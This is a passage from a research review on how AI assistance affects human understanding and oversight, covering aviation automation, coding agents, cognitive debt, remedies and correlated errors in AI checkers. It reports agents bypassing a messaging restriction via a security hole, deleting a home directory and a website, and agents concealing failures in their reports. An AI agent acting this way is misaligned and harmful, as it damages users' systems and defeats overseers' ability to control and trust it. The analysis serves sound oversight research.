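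The captain kept the aircraft under control for several minutes, apparently without knowing what was causing the problem. A person who can't explain the problem he is coping with has trouble handing it over to somebody else, and he can't tell which of his actions is helping. At one point the captain had the flaps partly extended again, which disabled MCAS. The flight could have landed safely if the flaps had stayed out, but the crew had no way of knowing this and retracted them again.

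Missing information explains the second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, less fully. Barshi and colleagues write that this crew "supposedly" knew about MCAS and had recently gone over the procedure for disabling it. A pilot who has been told that a system exists may still not recognise that it is operating when several alarms are going off.

Neither crash, then, is evidence that smooth assistance erodes understanding. Missing information wasn't the only cause. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, reports that Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. Karmini and Mason (2019), in *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, wrote that the aircraft crashed "partly" because nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly. The Los Angeles Times (2019) version omits "partly". Many retellings of accidents leave out other causes in this way.

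### When an AI agent damages a live system

Few software failures receive investigations like these, so most of the evidence comes from the people involved. Alexey Grigorev's account of the agent that deleted his course website shows a lapse in checking, but doesn't establish how well he understood the system.

In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) report two more stories from interviews with 20 people who build coding agents. One interviewee described an agent in a live system that restricted broadcasting messages. The agent spent nearly an hour writing scripts, found a security hole and got around the restriction. Another described an agent that launched several thousand sub-agents. The sub-agents ran out of room for their instructions in their context windows and deleted the user's home directory, which holds personal files.

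Neither account shows what the person in charge did or didn't understand. Both agents got past limits that the software should have enforced. Someone who understood the live system well might have stopped the first agent during that hour, but only if she had been watching. The builders don't blame ignorance either. "Everyone knows it is dangerous," one of them said, adding that his colleagues pressed on for the sake of efficiency.

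*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) reports one developer's account of submitting code that AI had mostly written in his first month at work. When a reviewer asked why the code had that structure, he couldn't answer, and he had to go back and learn how it worked. This is clearer evidence of missing understanding than the stories of deleted files, because the reviewer's question tested what the developer knew and nothing in those stories did. After an incident, a company could run a similar test by asking the operator to work out, without the agent, what had changed and what depended on it.

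### What programmers mean by cognitive debt

Many programmers now call this kind of gap cognitive debt. The term spread after the software engineering researcher Margaret-Anne Storey wrote a blog post about it in February 2026. Storey uses it to mean the erosion of the understanding that a team of developers shares. She distinguishes it from technical debt, which is in the code, and intent debt, which is the loss of the goals and reasons the team should have written down.

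Defining the debt for the team as a whole matters because one programmer's ignorance does little harm if a colleague knows the answer. The experiments on code comprehension tested people individually, so they can't show whether a whole team would have lost the knowledge. But when agents write the code, there may be no colleague who knows the answer. A reviewer normally assumes that whoever submitted a change understands it, but if an agent wrote the code, that person may know little more than the reviewer does.

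In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) reviewed what programmers have written about the problem. They found 135 candidate sources, mainly through web searches, and kept 76 after screening for relevance and quality. Of these, 58 were articles by practitioners and 11 came from companies. They grouped the sources' statements about causes, effects and remedies into themes.

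The same causes come up repeatedly. Programmers accept code because it looks polished and works. Agents produce it faster than a team can understand it, so reviewers read each change less closely. The reasons for a design often exist only in a conversation with the AI, and are lost when the session ends. Managers reward speed, which leaves programmers less time to understand the code.

One of Lyu's interviewees, who had more than 16 years' experience, hadn't written a line of code himself in six months but had submitted over 100,000 lines, or roughly 800 every working day. Another said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, which nobody could really read. "People have started to give up," he said. The agents also made the code harder to follow by adding new layers without reorganising the existing code and by leaving unused old versions in place.

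The accounts differ on whether programmers notice the debt. Many of the articles that Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed describe it as hidden, because the code works and the tests pass, so nobody discovers the gap until something breaks or has to change. But Lyu's interviewees often knew what they were putting off. One said, "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code," but felt he had to keep moving. A developer in Latif's study accepted code he doubted because he had already paid for the AI to generate it, and planned to fix any bugs later.

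These programmers knew they should read the code but had no time to do it, whereas the pilots of Air France 447 didn't know what they had misunderstood. Better training might have helped the pilots, but it will do little for programmers who lack the time.

### Handing the diagnosis back to the agent

When code that nobody understands goes wrong, some teams ask an agent to repair it. One of Lyu's interviewees said he gives the bug to the AI, asks it to analyse and fix it, and then runs regression tests, which check that whatever worked before still works. Lyu and colleagues also surveyed 80 other people who build such agents, and 53.9% rated this practice as effective, the lowest rating for any of the 12 practices in the survey.

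The routine is quick, and it is safe enough if the tests would catch a bad repair. But 18 of the 20 interviewees said they lacked a trustworthy way to tell whether an agent's output was good. Existing tests may be incomplete or out of date, and they mostly check whether a program does its job, not whether it is secure or easy to maintain. If the agent writes the code, explains the failure and makes the repair, the tests are the only independent check left, and a fault they don't cover can go unnoticed.

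A programmer who hands over the diagnosis also loses the practice that would have rebuilt their understanding. Tavantzis and colleagues suggest this could become a loop, in which people who no longer understand their system rely more on AI for decisions they can't evaluate, and so understand it even less. This is a plausible extension of Bainbridge's argument, but they point out that nobody has yet studied whether it happens.

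One of Lyu's interviewees does not regard this as a loss. He compared AI to compilers, which programmers also distrusted at first. They used to check the machine code that compilers produced, but most eventually stopped. He would go further and keep only the specifications, tests and tools, so that AI could rewrite the program whenever necessary.

The comparison with compilers is weaker than it looks, because programmers could stop checking compilers only once compilers had become dependable. Another interviewee could run an agent twice in an identical setup and get different scores. Several interviewees had also seen their systems get better or worse when an AI company updated its model, although they had changed nothing themselves. Agents may become dependable enough for the comparison to hold. Even then, somebody would have to understand the specifications and tests well enough to know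 what they leave out.

### How closely people check

According to Lyu and colleagues, Anthropic reported that its agent Claude Code wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. At companies like this, engineers mostly see new code when they review it. One of Lyu's interviewees said that his team now writes code effortlessly and puts most of its effort into reviewing it. The 80% figure doesn't show how carefully engineers read the code, though.

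Latif and colleagues asked 116 people in Bangladesh who use AI coding assistants, most of them software engineers, what they do with the code they get.

| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Had accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug | 99.1% |
| Had relied on AI to solve a problem and then not understood the solution | 93.1% |
| Read every line thoroughly before running the code | 25.0% |
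| Read the code but expect to miss subtle errors | 44.8% |
| Skim the code or run it immediately | 30.2% |
| Feel that their skills are eroding | 28.4% |

The highest figures are less alarming than they appear, because nearly every programmer has accepted buggy code at some time, whoever wrote it, and someone who failed to understand one solution in two years could truthfully agree with the second statement. The figures on reading are more informative because they describe a habit. About half of the people with eight or more years' experience said they read every line, compared with roughly one in ten of those with less. People who said they read more carefully also reported accepting fewer bugs (a correlation of −0.53). But each person supplied both answers, and people who like to think of themselves as careful may give flattering answers to both.

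The researchers therefore also watched 14 developers build a small application with their own AI tools. Partway through, they asked each one to explain, fix or change part of it. Three who had written the critical code themselves went straight to the right file, while three others couldn't find it. Two developers who had typed almost none of their code were just as quick as those who had written theirs, because their teams' standing instructions had made the agent organise it in a way they already knew.

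Latif and colleagues conclude that understanding depended on having written the code or knowing its conventions, not on seniority. The experiments on code comprehension didn't test the role of conventions. The claim about seniority is doubtful, because all three people who couldn't find their code were among the group's five juniors.

One of those three had stopped the agent when he saw its reasoning go wrong, but he still couldn't find a small bug in the finished program. His session shows why how often people approve or interrupt an agent is a poor measure of understanding, though toolmakers can easily count it. A developer may interrupt because a mistake is obvious, without knowing how the rest of the program works. A developer who approves everything may have good reason to trust the agent on that task, or may not be reading at all. To tell these cases apart, a company would have to check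 whether the approved changes were correct and whether the people who approved them could explain them.

### Selection and fashion

The articles that Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed can't show how common cognitive debt is. The search terms included "cognitive debt" and "lack of understanding", and the researchers kept only sources that discussed the problem in some depth. A programmer who understands her AI-written code has little reason to write such an article, and the search would probably miss it if she did. The researchers accept this limit and don't report how often each theme came up.

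The topic's popularity also affected what people wrote. Of the 76 sources, 16 appeared in March 2026, more than in any other month, and Storey's post had come out just before. The researchers excluded articles that merely restated her position, but people who have all read the same post aren't independent witnesses. The worry is older than her post, since the earliest source dates from February 2025, a year before it. But she gave the worry a name, which made it easier to discuss and perhaps made people quicker to see it.

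Storey is also one of the review's authors. The team took its working definition from her work and tested its search partly by whether it found her posts. The team also cites another paper she co-wrote, the experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues, as empirical support for the concern, although comprehension in that experiment differed little between people with and without AI. The term, the collected testimony and some of the cited evidence therefore come from overlapping groups of people, though this doesn't make the review wrong.

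The interviews have a different bias. All of Lyu's interviewees build coding agents for a living, and 15 of the 20 work at large technology companies, so they have reasons to describe agents favourably. Their admission that colleagues have given up reading the code is more credible because it goes against their own interest. But they also use agents more heavily than most programmers do, so their experience may not be typical. Latif's respondents, recruited through professional networks and Facebook groups, all used AI regularly too, so the sample excludes anyone who had tried it and stopped.

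Practitioners' estimates of the damage need the most caution. According to one article in the review, a repair that takes ten minutes when someone understands the system takes four hours when nobody does, which is 24 times as long. Oertel and colleagues measured far smaller penalties, but they used tiny programs that participants knew contained faults, so the penalty in a large live system could well be greater. Companies could measure this penalty by using their own incident records to compare repair times for code that someone on the team could explain before the incident and code that nobody could.

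## Ways of working that preserve understanding

Programmers who questioned the AI's code, or who reviewed an agent's edits file by file, tended to understand more, but they had chosen to work that way, so these habits may not be the cause. Researchers have tried getting people to put in more effort, redesigning the tools, and having people practice without help. Two of these approaches made people better at repairing faults or rejecting wrong advice. Most of the other evidence comes from memory tests, quizzes and people's own ratings.

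### Knowing that a test is coming

*Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021) reports three experiments with 172 students each. The students copied arrangements of pictures from one window on a tablet to another, and could see only one window at a time. They could memorise several pictures at each look, or offload the remembering by looking again for every picture.

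In the first experiment, half the students had to wait two seconds each time they reopened the original. They looked at it less often than the other students and took 55 seconds per arrangement instead of 49, not counting the waits. On a later surprise test, they put 7.1 of 12 pictures back in the right place, compared with 5.9 for the others.

In the third experiment, half the students had to copy one picture at a time, the most offloading the task allows. Half of each group knew that a memory test would follow.

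| How students copied | Knew about the test | Seconds per arrangement | Pictures put back correctly (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they liked | No | 42.6 | 4.7 |
| As they liked | Yes | 45.4 | 5.2 |
| One at a time | No | 35.4 | 1.8 |
| One at a time | Yes | 45.4 | 4.2 |

Among students who didn't expect a test, copying one picture at a time cut what they remembered by more than half. Students who expected a test avoided most of that loss, but still recognised slightly fewer pictures than students who copied as they liked. They also took ten seconds longer per arrangement, which cancelled out all the time saved by copying one at a time.

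A likely explanation is that offloading frees attention, which people use for learning only if they mean to learn. But intention wasn't enough in the second experiment, where all the students could look as often as they liked at arrangements of eight pictures. Those who could look without waiting remembered about one picture fewer than those who had to wait, whether or not they knew about the test. Shen and Tamkin's programmers also knew that a quiz would follow, and those with AI still learned less. A manager could easily warn engineers that someone will question them about the code they submit. But Grinschgl's students only had to remember where pictures went, so the experiments can't show whether a warning would improve understanding.

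### Explaining code before using it

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 64 studies in which prompting learners to explain material to themselves moderately improved their learning.

In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) built a coding tool that can require users to explain each piece of AI-generated code before the tool inserts it. Seventy-eight novices had up to 90 minutes to build a website for choosing university courses. A third worked without AI, a third used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely, and a third used Claude with the explanation requirement. A second AI model graded the explanations. If a novice merely restated the code, the model asked guiding questions and the novice tried again. Novices needed 2.4 attempts on average to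 pass.

The experimenter then switched off the AI and planted a fault in each program. The site showed a course as added without waiting for the database to confirm it, so the course vanished when the page reloaded. The novices had 30 minutes to find and fix the fault.

| | No AI | Unrestricted AI | AI with required explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average building time (minutes) | 88 | 48 | 65 |
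| Score on automated tests | 65% | 92% | 89% |
| Repaired the fault | 18 of 26 (69%) | 6 of 26 (23%) | 16 of 26 (62%) |

Requiring AI users to explain the code raised their repair rate by 38 percentage points. The sample was small, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 63 points, but even 14 would be worthwhile. Comparisons with the group without AI are less reliable, because its members typically ran out of time with much of the site unfinished.

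However, the tool's standard question was how the code handled "state updates", meaning changes to the program's record of things such as a student's courses. The planted fault was in that part of the program. Of the novices who had to give explanations and then repaired the fault, 64% said having to explain the code was the only reason they knew where to look. They may have understood the whole program better, or the tool may have directed them to the part that later broke. Planting another fault in a part the tool hadn't asked about would help show which explanation is right. The novices also made the repair straight after building the program, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit would last until a real failure months later.

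### Thinking before seeing the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested a method that demands less of the user. They recruited 199 people online, showed them photographs of meals, and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others saw it only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button to ask for it.

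When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people without AI. Delaying the suggestion raised this to 27%, closing nearly half of the gap. There was no significant difference between the three kinds of delay.

Across all the meals, including those where the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about equally often with the delays (57%) and without them (56%). People who had the delays probably rejected some good suggestions along with the bad ones. Delaying advice is therefore most useful where following a wrong suggestion does more harm than ignoring a right one.

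This experiment is direct evidence that people can get better at catching an AI's mistakes, but it doesn't show that they understood more. The participants already knew something about food, and the delay gave them a reason to use that knowledge. A delay might also help the mammogram readers who missed cancers they had previously found alone, but it wouldn't help a programmer who has never learned how her system works.

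### A map of the program

*Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding tool built to make an agent's work easier to follow without requiring extra steps. The tool displays a live map of the program beside the chat. Boxes show what each part of the program does, and labelled arrows show how the parts work together. A box blinks while the agent is working on that part, and developers can edit the map to request a change.

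Sixteen developers used the same agent to make three successive changes to an existing program. Eight had the map and eight had only the chat. Everyone then answered questions about the program with their interface still open, but could no longer send requests to the agent.

| Median result | With the map | Chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the features they had built (of 16) | 6.0 | 5.5 |
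| Relationships between parts (of 18) | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Exact locations in the code (of 5) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Extra minutes on later tasks, compared with the first | 0.4 | 4.5 |

Overall understanding of the new features was similarly poor in both groups, with each earning 44 of a possible 128 points. The map may have given developers more knowledge of how parts fit together and less of where to find the code. Chou and colleagues point out that a developer can recover a forgotten location with a search, whereas working out how several parts interact may mean reading many files. That would make it a good tradeoff, but with eight people in each group, both differences could be due to chance. Developers with the map may also have been reading relationships off the screen rather than remembering them.

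The clearest difference was in speed. Developers with only the chat slowed down as the program grew, while those with the map kept roughly the same pace. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison and want to see it repeated.

Developers mostly used the map for reading. Only 4 of their 47 requests to the agent started from the map, and one person made all four. All eight admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them. The experiment didn't test whether the map helps people find faults, and it gave developers little reason to understand the program. Developers in both groups described pasting the task description straight into the agent, and every attempt passed the tests.

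### Tutors that ask questions

If a safeguard teaches people better habits, they might keep those habits after it is gone. Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?*, looked for this effect in a graduate robotics course at EPFL, a Swiss university. They randomly assigned students to one of two tutors, both running on GPT-5, for three programming sessions over six weeks. One tutor replied with questions that led students towards a solution. The other made students improve requests that were vague or just sought the answer before it would respond. The analysis covers the 66 students who attended the last session.

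Students with the questioning tutor did worse on the programming tasks in the first session but had caught up by the second. Gains in test scores did not differ between the groups in the first two sessions, but in the third, the students with the questioning tutor gained 0.72 standard deviations more than the other group. They had started that session about half a standard deviation behind, so they finished only about 0.2 ahead. Some of their gain may also be regression to the mean.

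The researchers then removed both tutors, and 52 of the students used an ordinary course chatbot during a three-week project. Of the 29 who had used the questioning tutor, 13 mainly asked for explanations and concepts, compared with 4 of the 23 from the other group. The habit therefore seems to have lasted a few weeks after the tutor was removed. This is encouraging because an earlier interface the researchers had tried improved students' requests only while it was in place.

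It is less clear whether understanding also lasted. Project teams with more of these students who sought explanations did better in an oral exam than teams with more students who mainly asked for debugging help. But keener students may both ask for explanations and do well in exams. Brender and colleagues don't report that the questioning tutor raised exam scores. They also had no group that used an ordinary chatbot from the start, so the experiment can't show that either tutor was better than an ordinary chatbot.

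### How often pilots should fly without automation

A simpler remedy suggested by Bainbridge's argument is to switch the automation off regularly. Aviation regulators require some manual flying and encourage more. According to *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025), airline pilots in Europe and the United States must pass proficiency checks every year, and since 2019 they have also had to train in preventing and recovering from a loss of control. The checks usually include only short stretches of manual flying.

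Regulators encourage pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights but don't set a minimum amount. In 2013 the European regulator encouraged pilots to do so where feasible. In 2017 the American regulator recommended that airlines let pilots disconnect the autopilot as often as is safe and practical. According to Leonidov, the rules don't specifically require manual practice more often than at the yearly checks.

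There is little evidence on how often pilots need to practice. Leonidov, who works for the airline VietJet Air, uses a standard forgetting curve:

skill after t months = starting skill × e^(−λt)

Leonidov assumes that pilots lose 30% of the relevant thinking skills in four months without practice, and that these skills should never fall below 80% of their starting level. On those assumptions, pilots would need to practice about every two and a half months. If they lost only 15% in four months, they would need to practice about every five and a half months.

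The answer depends heavily on the assumed 30% loss, which has weak support. Leonidov attributes the figure to NASA's experiment with Boeing 747 pilots, but that experiment had no earlier scores, so it couldn't have measured a decline. A trial that assigned pilots to practice at different intervals would give a much better answer.

Which skills pilots practice may matter more than how often they practice. Thinking skills fade faster than handling skills, so a pilot who disconnects the autopilot but still follows the flight management system's route is mostly practicing handling. Navigating without that system would be better practice for the thinking skills. Working without help may not be enough by itself to preserve skill, if the Polish colonoscopy doctors really did lose skill while still doing many examinations without AI.

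### Using AI to train doctors

Medical schools and hospitals also use AI to teach diagnostic skills. In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) had eight trainee radiologists in Italy rate the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia in 150 chest X-rays on a scale from 0 to 18. The trainees rated 50 without AI, 50 with the option to consult it, and 50 with its ratings displayed.

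With AI, the trainees made smaller errors, and a measure of agreement between them rose from 0.67 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement. Savardi and colleagues also report that the trainees resisted the AI's larger errors. But eight people consulting the same software would agree more even if they had learned nothing, and the researchers didn't test them without AI afterwards, so the study can't show that the trainees' own skill improved.

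Other studies tested what trainees had learned. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 12 trainee radiologists learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who studied alone scored 38 out of 100 afterwards, those who trained with diagnostic software scored 52, and those taught by an expert scored 54. In a larger, 18-month randomised trial at several hospitals, trainees who learned with AI diagnosed thyroid nodules more accurately than those who had conventional teaching, as did trainees who had specialist training without AI.

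Results for medical students are mixed. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, a review, describes one study in which students got better at spotting hip fractures after training with AI on 100 cases. In another, students who trained on 15 chest X-rays did no better than a control group. The second task was also harder, because a chest X-ray can show many different problems, and the software was less accurate at it.

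AI can therefore teach a diagnostic skill, at least when trainees work through enough cases and the software is good. Since experienced radiologists are less likely than beginners to follow wrong advice, this training might also help doctors catch an AI's mistakes. Testing that would require a separate study in which the AI gives wrong advice on some cases.

### What the remedies cost

Most of these remedies take up some of the time that AI saves. In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, unrestricted AI cut building time by about 40 minutes, and having to explain the code added back 16 minutes, or about two-fifths of the saving. The extra time is worth spending on a program that somebody will have to repair without AI, but not on one that nobody will use again.

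Users often dislike the extra effort. Of the novices who had to explain their code, 72% at first called the requirement annoying or an obstacle. Brender's students rated the questioning tutor as less helpful for learning, although their test scores had risen more with it. In *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* (2025), students found fully automated note-taking easiest to use but understood the lecture least, even when they could consult the notes. Students who got partial help from AI understood it best.

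The dislike isn't always strong. Buçinca and colleagues stress that people gave the most effective designs the lowest ratings, but the average ratings were close. On a five-point scale of wanting to use the system often, the delayed designs averaged 3.6 and the immediate ones 3.8, a difference that could be due to chance. People did find the delayed designs more complex.

Leaving the choice to users is still risky. *Get the unbalance right* describes research showing that people offload more than they need to, and even more if they were allowed to offload before. A programmer who is used to accepting code with one click will probably switch off an optional safeguard, especially near a deadline. A company that wants its engineers to explain certain changes will probably have to require them to.

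Requiring programmers to explain code could waste experts' time, even if it helps beginners. Sankaranarayanan tested only novices and accepts that experienced programmers might gain nothing from explaining code they already understand. He suggests a tool that requires less explanation as the user shows more competence, but hasn't yet tested one.

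## Whether an overseer must understand the system an AI agent acts on

Explaining code, delaying advice and practising without help all take time. That time is well spent only if overseers need the understanding that these methods preserve. The argument that they do need it runs as follows:

1. Oversight of an AI agent works only if the overseer notices the agent's errors and responds to them correctly.
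2. Noticing errors and responding correctly both depend on understanding the system the agent acts on.
3. AI assistance reduces people's understanding of that system.
4. So AI assistance weakens oversight.

Premise 1 is an assumption, and is close to a definition of successful oversight. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) treats it as a requirement for any system that keeps a person involved. The premise has exceptions, though. When stopping the agent has little downside, an overseer can halt it whenever something looks odd, and may prevent harm without knowing what went wrong.

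There is some evidence that noticing and responding depend on understanding (premise 2). In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people who rated their understanding of a program higher found its faults faster. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, students who understood their code better extended it more successfully. General programming ability could explain both results. In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, which is closer to a direct test, novices who had to explain AI-written code repaired it more often, but they were fixing a program alone, not supervising an agent.

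*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 people supervising a coding agent on Python tasks. The agent sometimes delivered correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed the automatic checks, and sometimes code with a defect that the checks didn't catch. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that produced no evidence of the defect, while others had the evidence but misread it. Running the wrong check may be carelessness, but misreading the evidence looks more like a gap in understanding.

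Researchers have tested premise 3, that assistance reduces understanding, more than the other premises. The experiments support it for code an AI has just written and for material people are beginning to learn. They support it less clearly for the larger system around that code and for skills experts already have.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion may matter less than it seems. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, an overseer should know what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would do, but only well enough to keep the risk down. An engineer who knows far more than that could forget a lot and oversee just as well. Weaker oversight also may not cause more harm if the agent makes fewer mistakes or something else catches them.

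### Knowing the system and knowing the AI

*Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a bug report for Vendetect, the company's tool for finding code copied from one project to another. The tool had crashed for a user, who asked Anthropic's model Claude for help. Claude attributed the crash to a function that calls itself repeatedly, which can exhaust a program's memory, and rewrote the function. The tool then stopped crashing but no longer produced any output.

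Vendetect's author knew that this function could never call itself more than a few times, so the diagnosis had to be wrong. The real cause was that the user's project contained two files whose names differed only in capitalisation, which a Mac treats as the same name by default. Anyone who ran the tool's existing tests would have seen that Claude's repair was bad, but finding the real cause required knowledge of how the program worked and some debugging.

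Understanding the AI, as distinct from the system it acts on, helps an overseer decide things like which jobs to give it, how closely to check the results and how far to believe its reports. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that conceal failures. An overseer who knows this will check the system itself as well as the agent's summary, but she has to understand the system well enough to interpret what she sees.

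Knowing an agent's track record doesn't remove that need. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. Recent models' average confidence is closer to their average success rate than earlier models' was. But on one of the two sets of tasks, their ratings are no better than earlier models' at separating successes from failures. An overseer might therefore know that an agent gets about 80% of its tasks right but have little idea which ones it got wrong, and somebody has to judge the work to find them.

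### The comparison with compilers

Programmers already rely on compilers, though few could follow the machine instructions that a compiler produces from a language such as C. *LLMs are compilers* argues that describing a program in English is the next step after writing it in such a language. By this reasoning, the overseer must know what the system is for and what a correct result looks like, but can leave the rest to the agent.

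Some evidence suggests that such higher-level knowledge is useful. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments that a scientist ran with a team of AI agents. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the human more often noticed results that made no physical or scientific sense. The human almost never made the repair. Shen and Tamkin expect remembering syntax to matter less as AI improves, but they consider debugging, reading code and understanding its concepts necessary for supervising AI-written code.

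Programmers can ignore machine code because the compiler guarantees to preserve what their program means. It may reorder and optimise instructions, but if it changes the meaning, the compiler has a bug. Trail of Bits showed that language models offer no such guarantee by asking three leading models of late 2025 to translate a tiny C function, which adds one to a number, into Python. All three gave the same natural but subtly wrong answer, missing a difference between the two languages. When the number is already the largest C can store, the C program may do anything, including crash, whereas in Python the number gets bigger.

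Agents also vary from one attempt to the next. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, the newest from mid-2026, five times on each task and scored their consistency as

consistency = average over tasks of (2 × success rate − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds at a task, or always fails, scores 1 for consistency on that task. One that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36. Consistency was low across all the models, even with the randomness setting at zero where possible. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning, although most still performed well despite technical faults such as a tool that stopped responding. Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the two years of releases the researchers tested.

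*But LLMs are not deterministic!* argues that engineers have always built reliable systems from unreliable parts. Memory management, caches and programs that run several jobs at once all behave unpredictably, and engineers manage them with specifications, tests and feedback. This answers the complaint about randomness well, but it doesn't resolve the ambiguity of requests. The rules of a programming language define which results are allowed, however the jobs are scheduled, while a request to "fix the authentication bug" doesn't specify what counts as fixed, so even an agent that did the same thing every time would have to guess.

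Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026) prove in *Position* that, under their assumptions, once a task is strict enough, describing the desired result in ordinary language takes longer than writing it in a formal one. English works badly when only one result is acceptable, though it works well when many are, as with a request for any reasonable colour scheme.

*Djinnlang* (2026) shows what would make the comparison with compilers hold. The programmer writes only specifications, and the system requires a proof that each one is unambiguous. A language model then writes the code and the proofs. Nobody needs to read the code, because the specification fully determines what it does. This works, though so far it takes a lot of resources, and the programmer still has to know whether the specification describes what she wants.

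An overseer may be able to ignore the layer below when code has a precise specification. A live system is harder because the effect of "remove the unused servers" depends on what is running at that moment, and recompiling won't restore a deleted database. Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, adds that a dependable compiler is the product of a software community. A programmer who doesn't understand her compiler is relying on other people who do. If an agent has built a company's payment system and nobody there has studied it, there is no such community to ask. *I still care about the code* (2025) answers the comparison with assembly from the position of the on-call engineer, who is the first to need help from people who understand the system.

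### Tests, alarms and a second AI

People are bad at watching for rare errors, so perhaps software should do it. Automatic tests can check every change an agent makes, however rare the errors are. They also turn silent defects into visible failures, which Dissanayake's participants caught easily. Good tests might therefore improve oversight more than a lot of training would.

A test catches only what somebody thought to test for, so somebody has to know the system to see what the tests leave out. If the agent wrote the tests as well as the code, both can contain the same misunderstanding. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that some treated test results as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct.

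Bainbridge described a further problem with alarms, which is that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. Nobody then sees a trend until the fault is beyond control. An agent that restarts a failing service every few minutes could hide a fault in the same way. Bainbridge wanted automation to monitor for unusual corrections and to make its own failures obvious.

A second AI can look for errors that nobody wrote a test for. How much it helps depends on whether the two models fail on the same things. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models judging the same false claims, where the first wrongly accepts a share p₁ of them and the second a share p₂. The share that both accept, so that neither raises an objection, is

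both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the models fail independently. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. With independent errors, both would accept only 0.5% of them. If the weaker model also made every error the better one made, both would accept 5%, and the second check would be worthless. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.25 between models' answers, which would put the figure at about 2.1%. That is four times the rate for independent errors, but less than half the better model's rate alone. A second AI is therefore worth having, but multiplying the two error rates would overstate how much it helps.

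Choosing a second model from another company doesn't help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, using two methods to read the models' judgements from their internal activity. With one method, both models in a pair accepted 8.9% of the false claims when they came from different families, and 9.8% when they came from the same family. With the other, the different-family pairs did slightly worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even across companies, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but a second model may be less likely to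 catch those that remain.

People can detect some errors that two models share even when nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, this check misses the error, and someone has to know that 61 is less than 72 to detect it.

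A human checker's errors aren't automatically independent of the AI's either. When the mammogram readers in Taib's experiment could see the software's marks, they missed more of the cancers that the software had missed. A person is most useful as a second check when she has her own grounds for judging the result, as the scientist in the X-ray experiments did. This is a reason to preserve overseers' understanding even where AI does most of the checking, though it applies mainly to the kinds of error that the AI checkers share.

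### A more accurate AI with a weaker overseer

Patients and customers care about how many mistakes get through, not how much the overseer knows. Radiologists in the Swedish screening trial caught a larger share of cancers with AI, regardless of any effect it had on their vigilance. If an AI makes few enough mistakes, some loss of understanding may be acceptable.

Whether it is depends on three numbers:

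uncaught errors = actions × error rate × (1 − share caught)

The catch rates from Oertel's experiment can serve as an illustration. People found 88.5% of the faults in programs they had written themselves and 80% of those in AI-assisted programs, so they missed 11.5% and 20%. Suppose that a person makes an error in 2% of 10,000 actions:

- Working alone, she lets through 10,000 × 2% × 11.5% = 23 errors.
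- With an AI that errs equally often, she lets through 10,000 × 2% × 20% = 40.
- With an AI that errs 1.15% of the time, she lets through 10,000 × 1.15% × 20% = 23.

To break even, the AI's error rate must be 42.5% lower than hers (1 − 11.5 ÷ 20), whatever her error rate is. This estimate is rough. Participants missed about 16 of 140 faults in their own code and 28 of 140 in AI-assisted code. If each fault is treated as a separate test, the reduction needed could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to two-thirds. The experimenters had also planted the faults, and participants knew to look for them, whereas an overseer on an ordinary day doesn't know to look.

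The answer changes a lot if the AI's errors are harder to spot:

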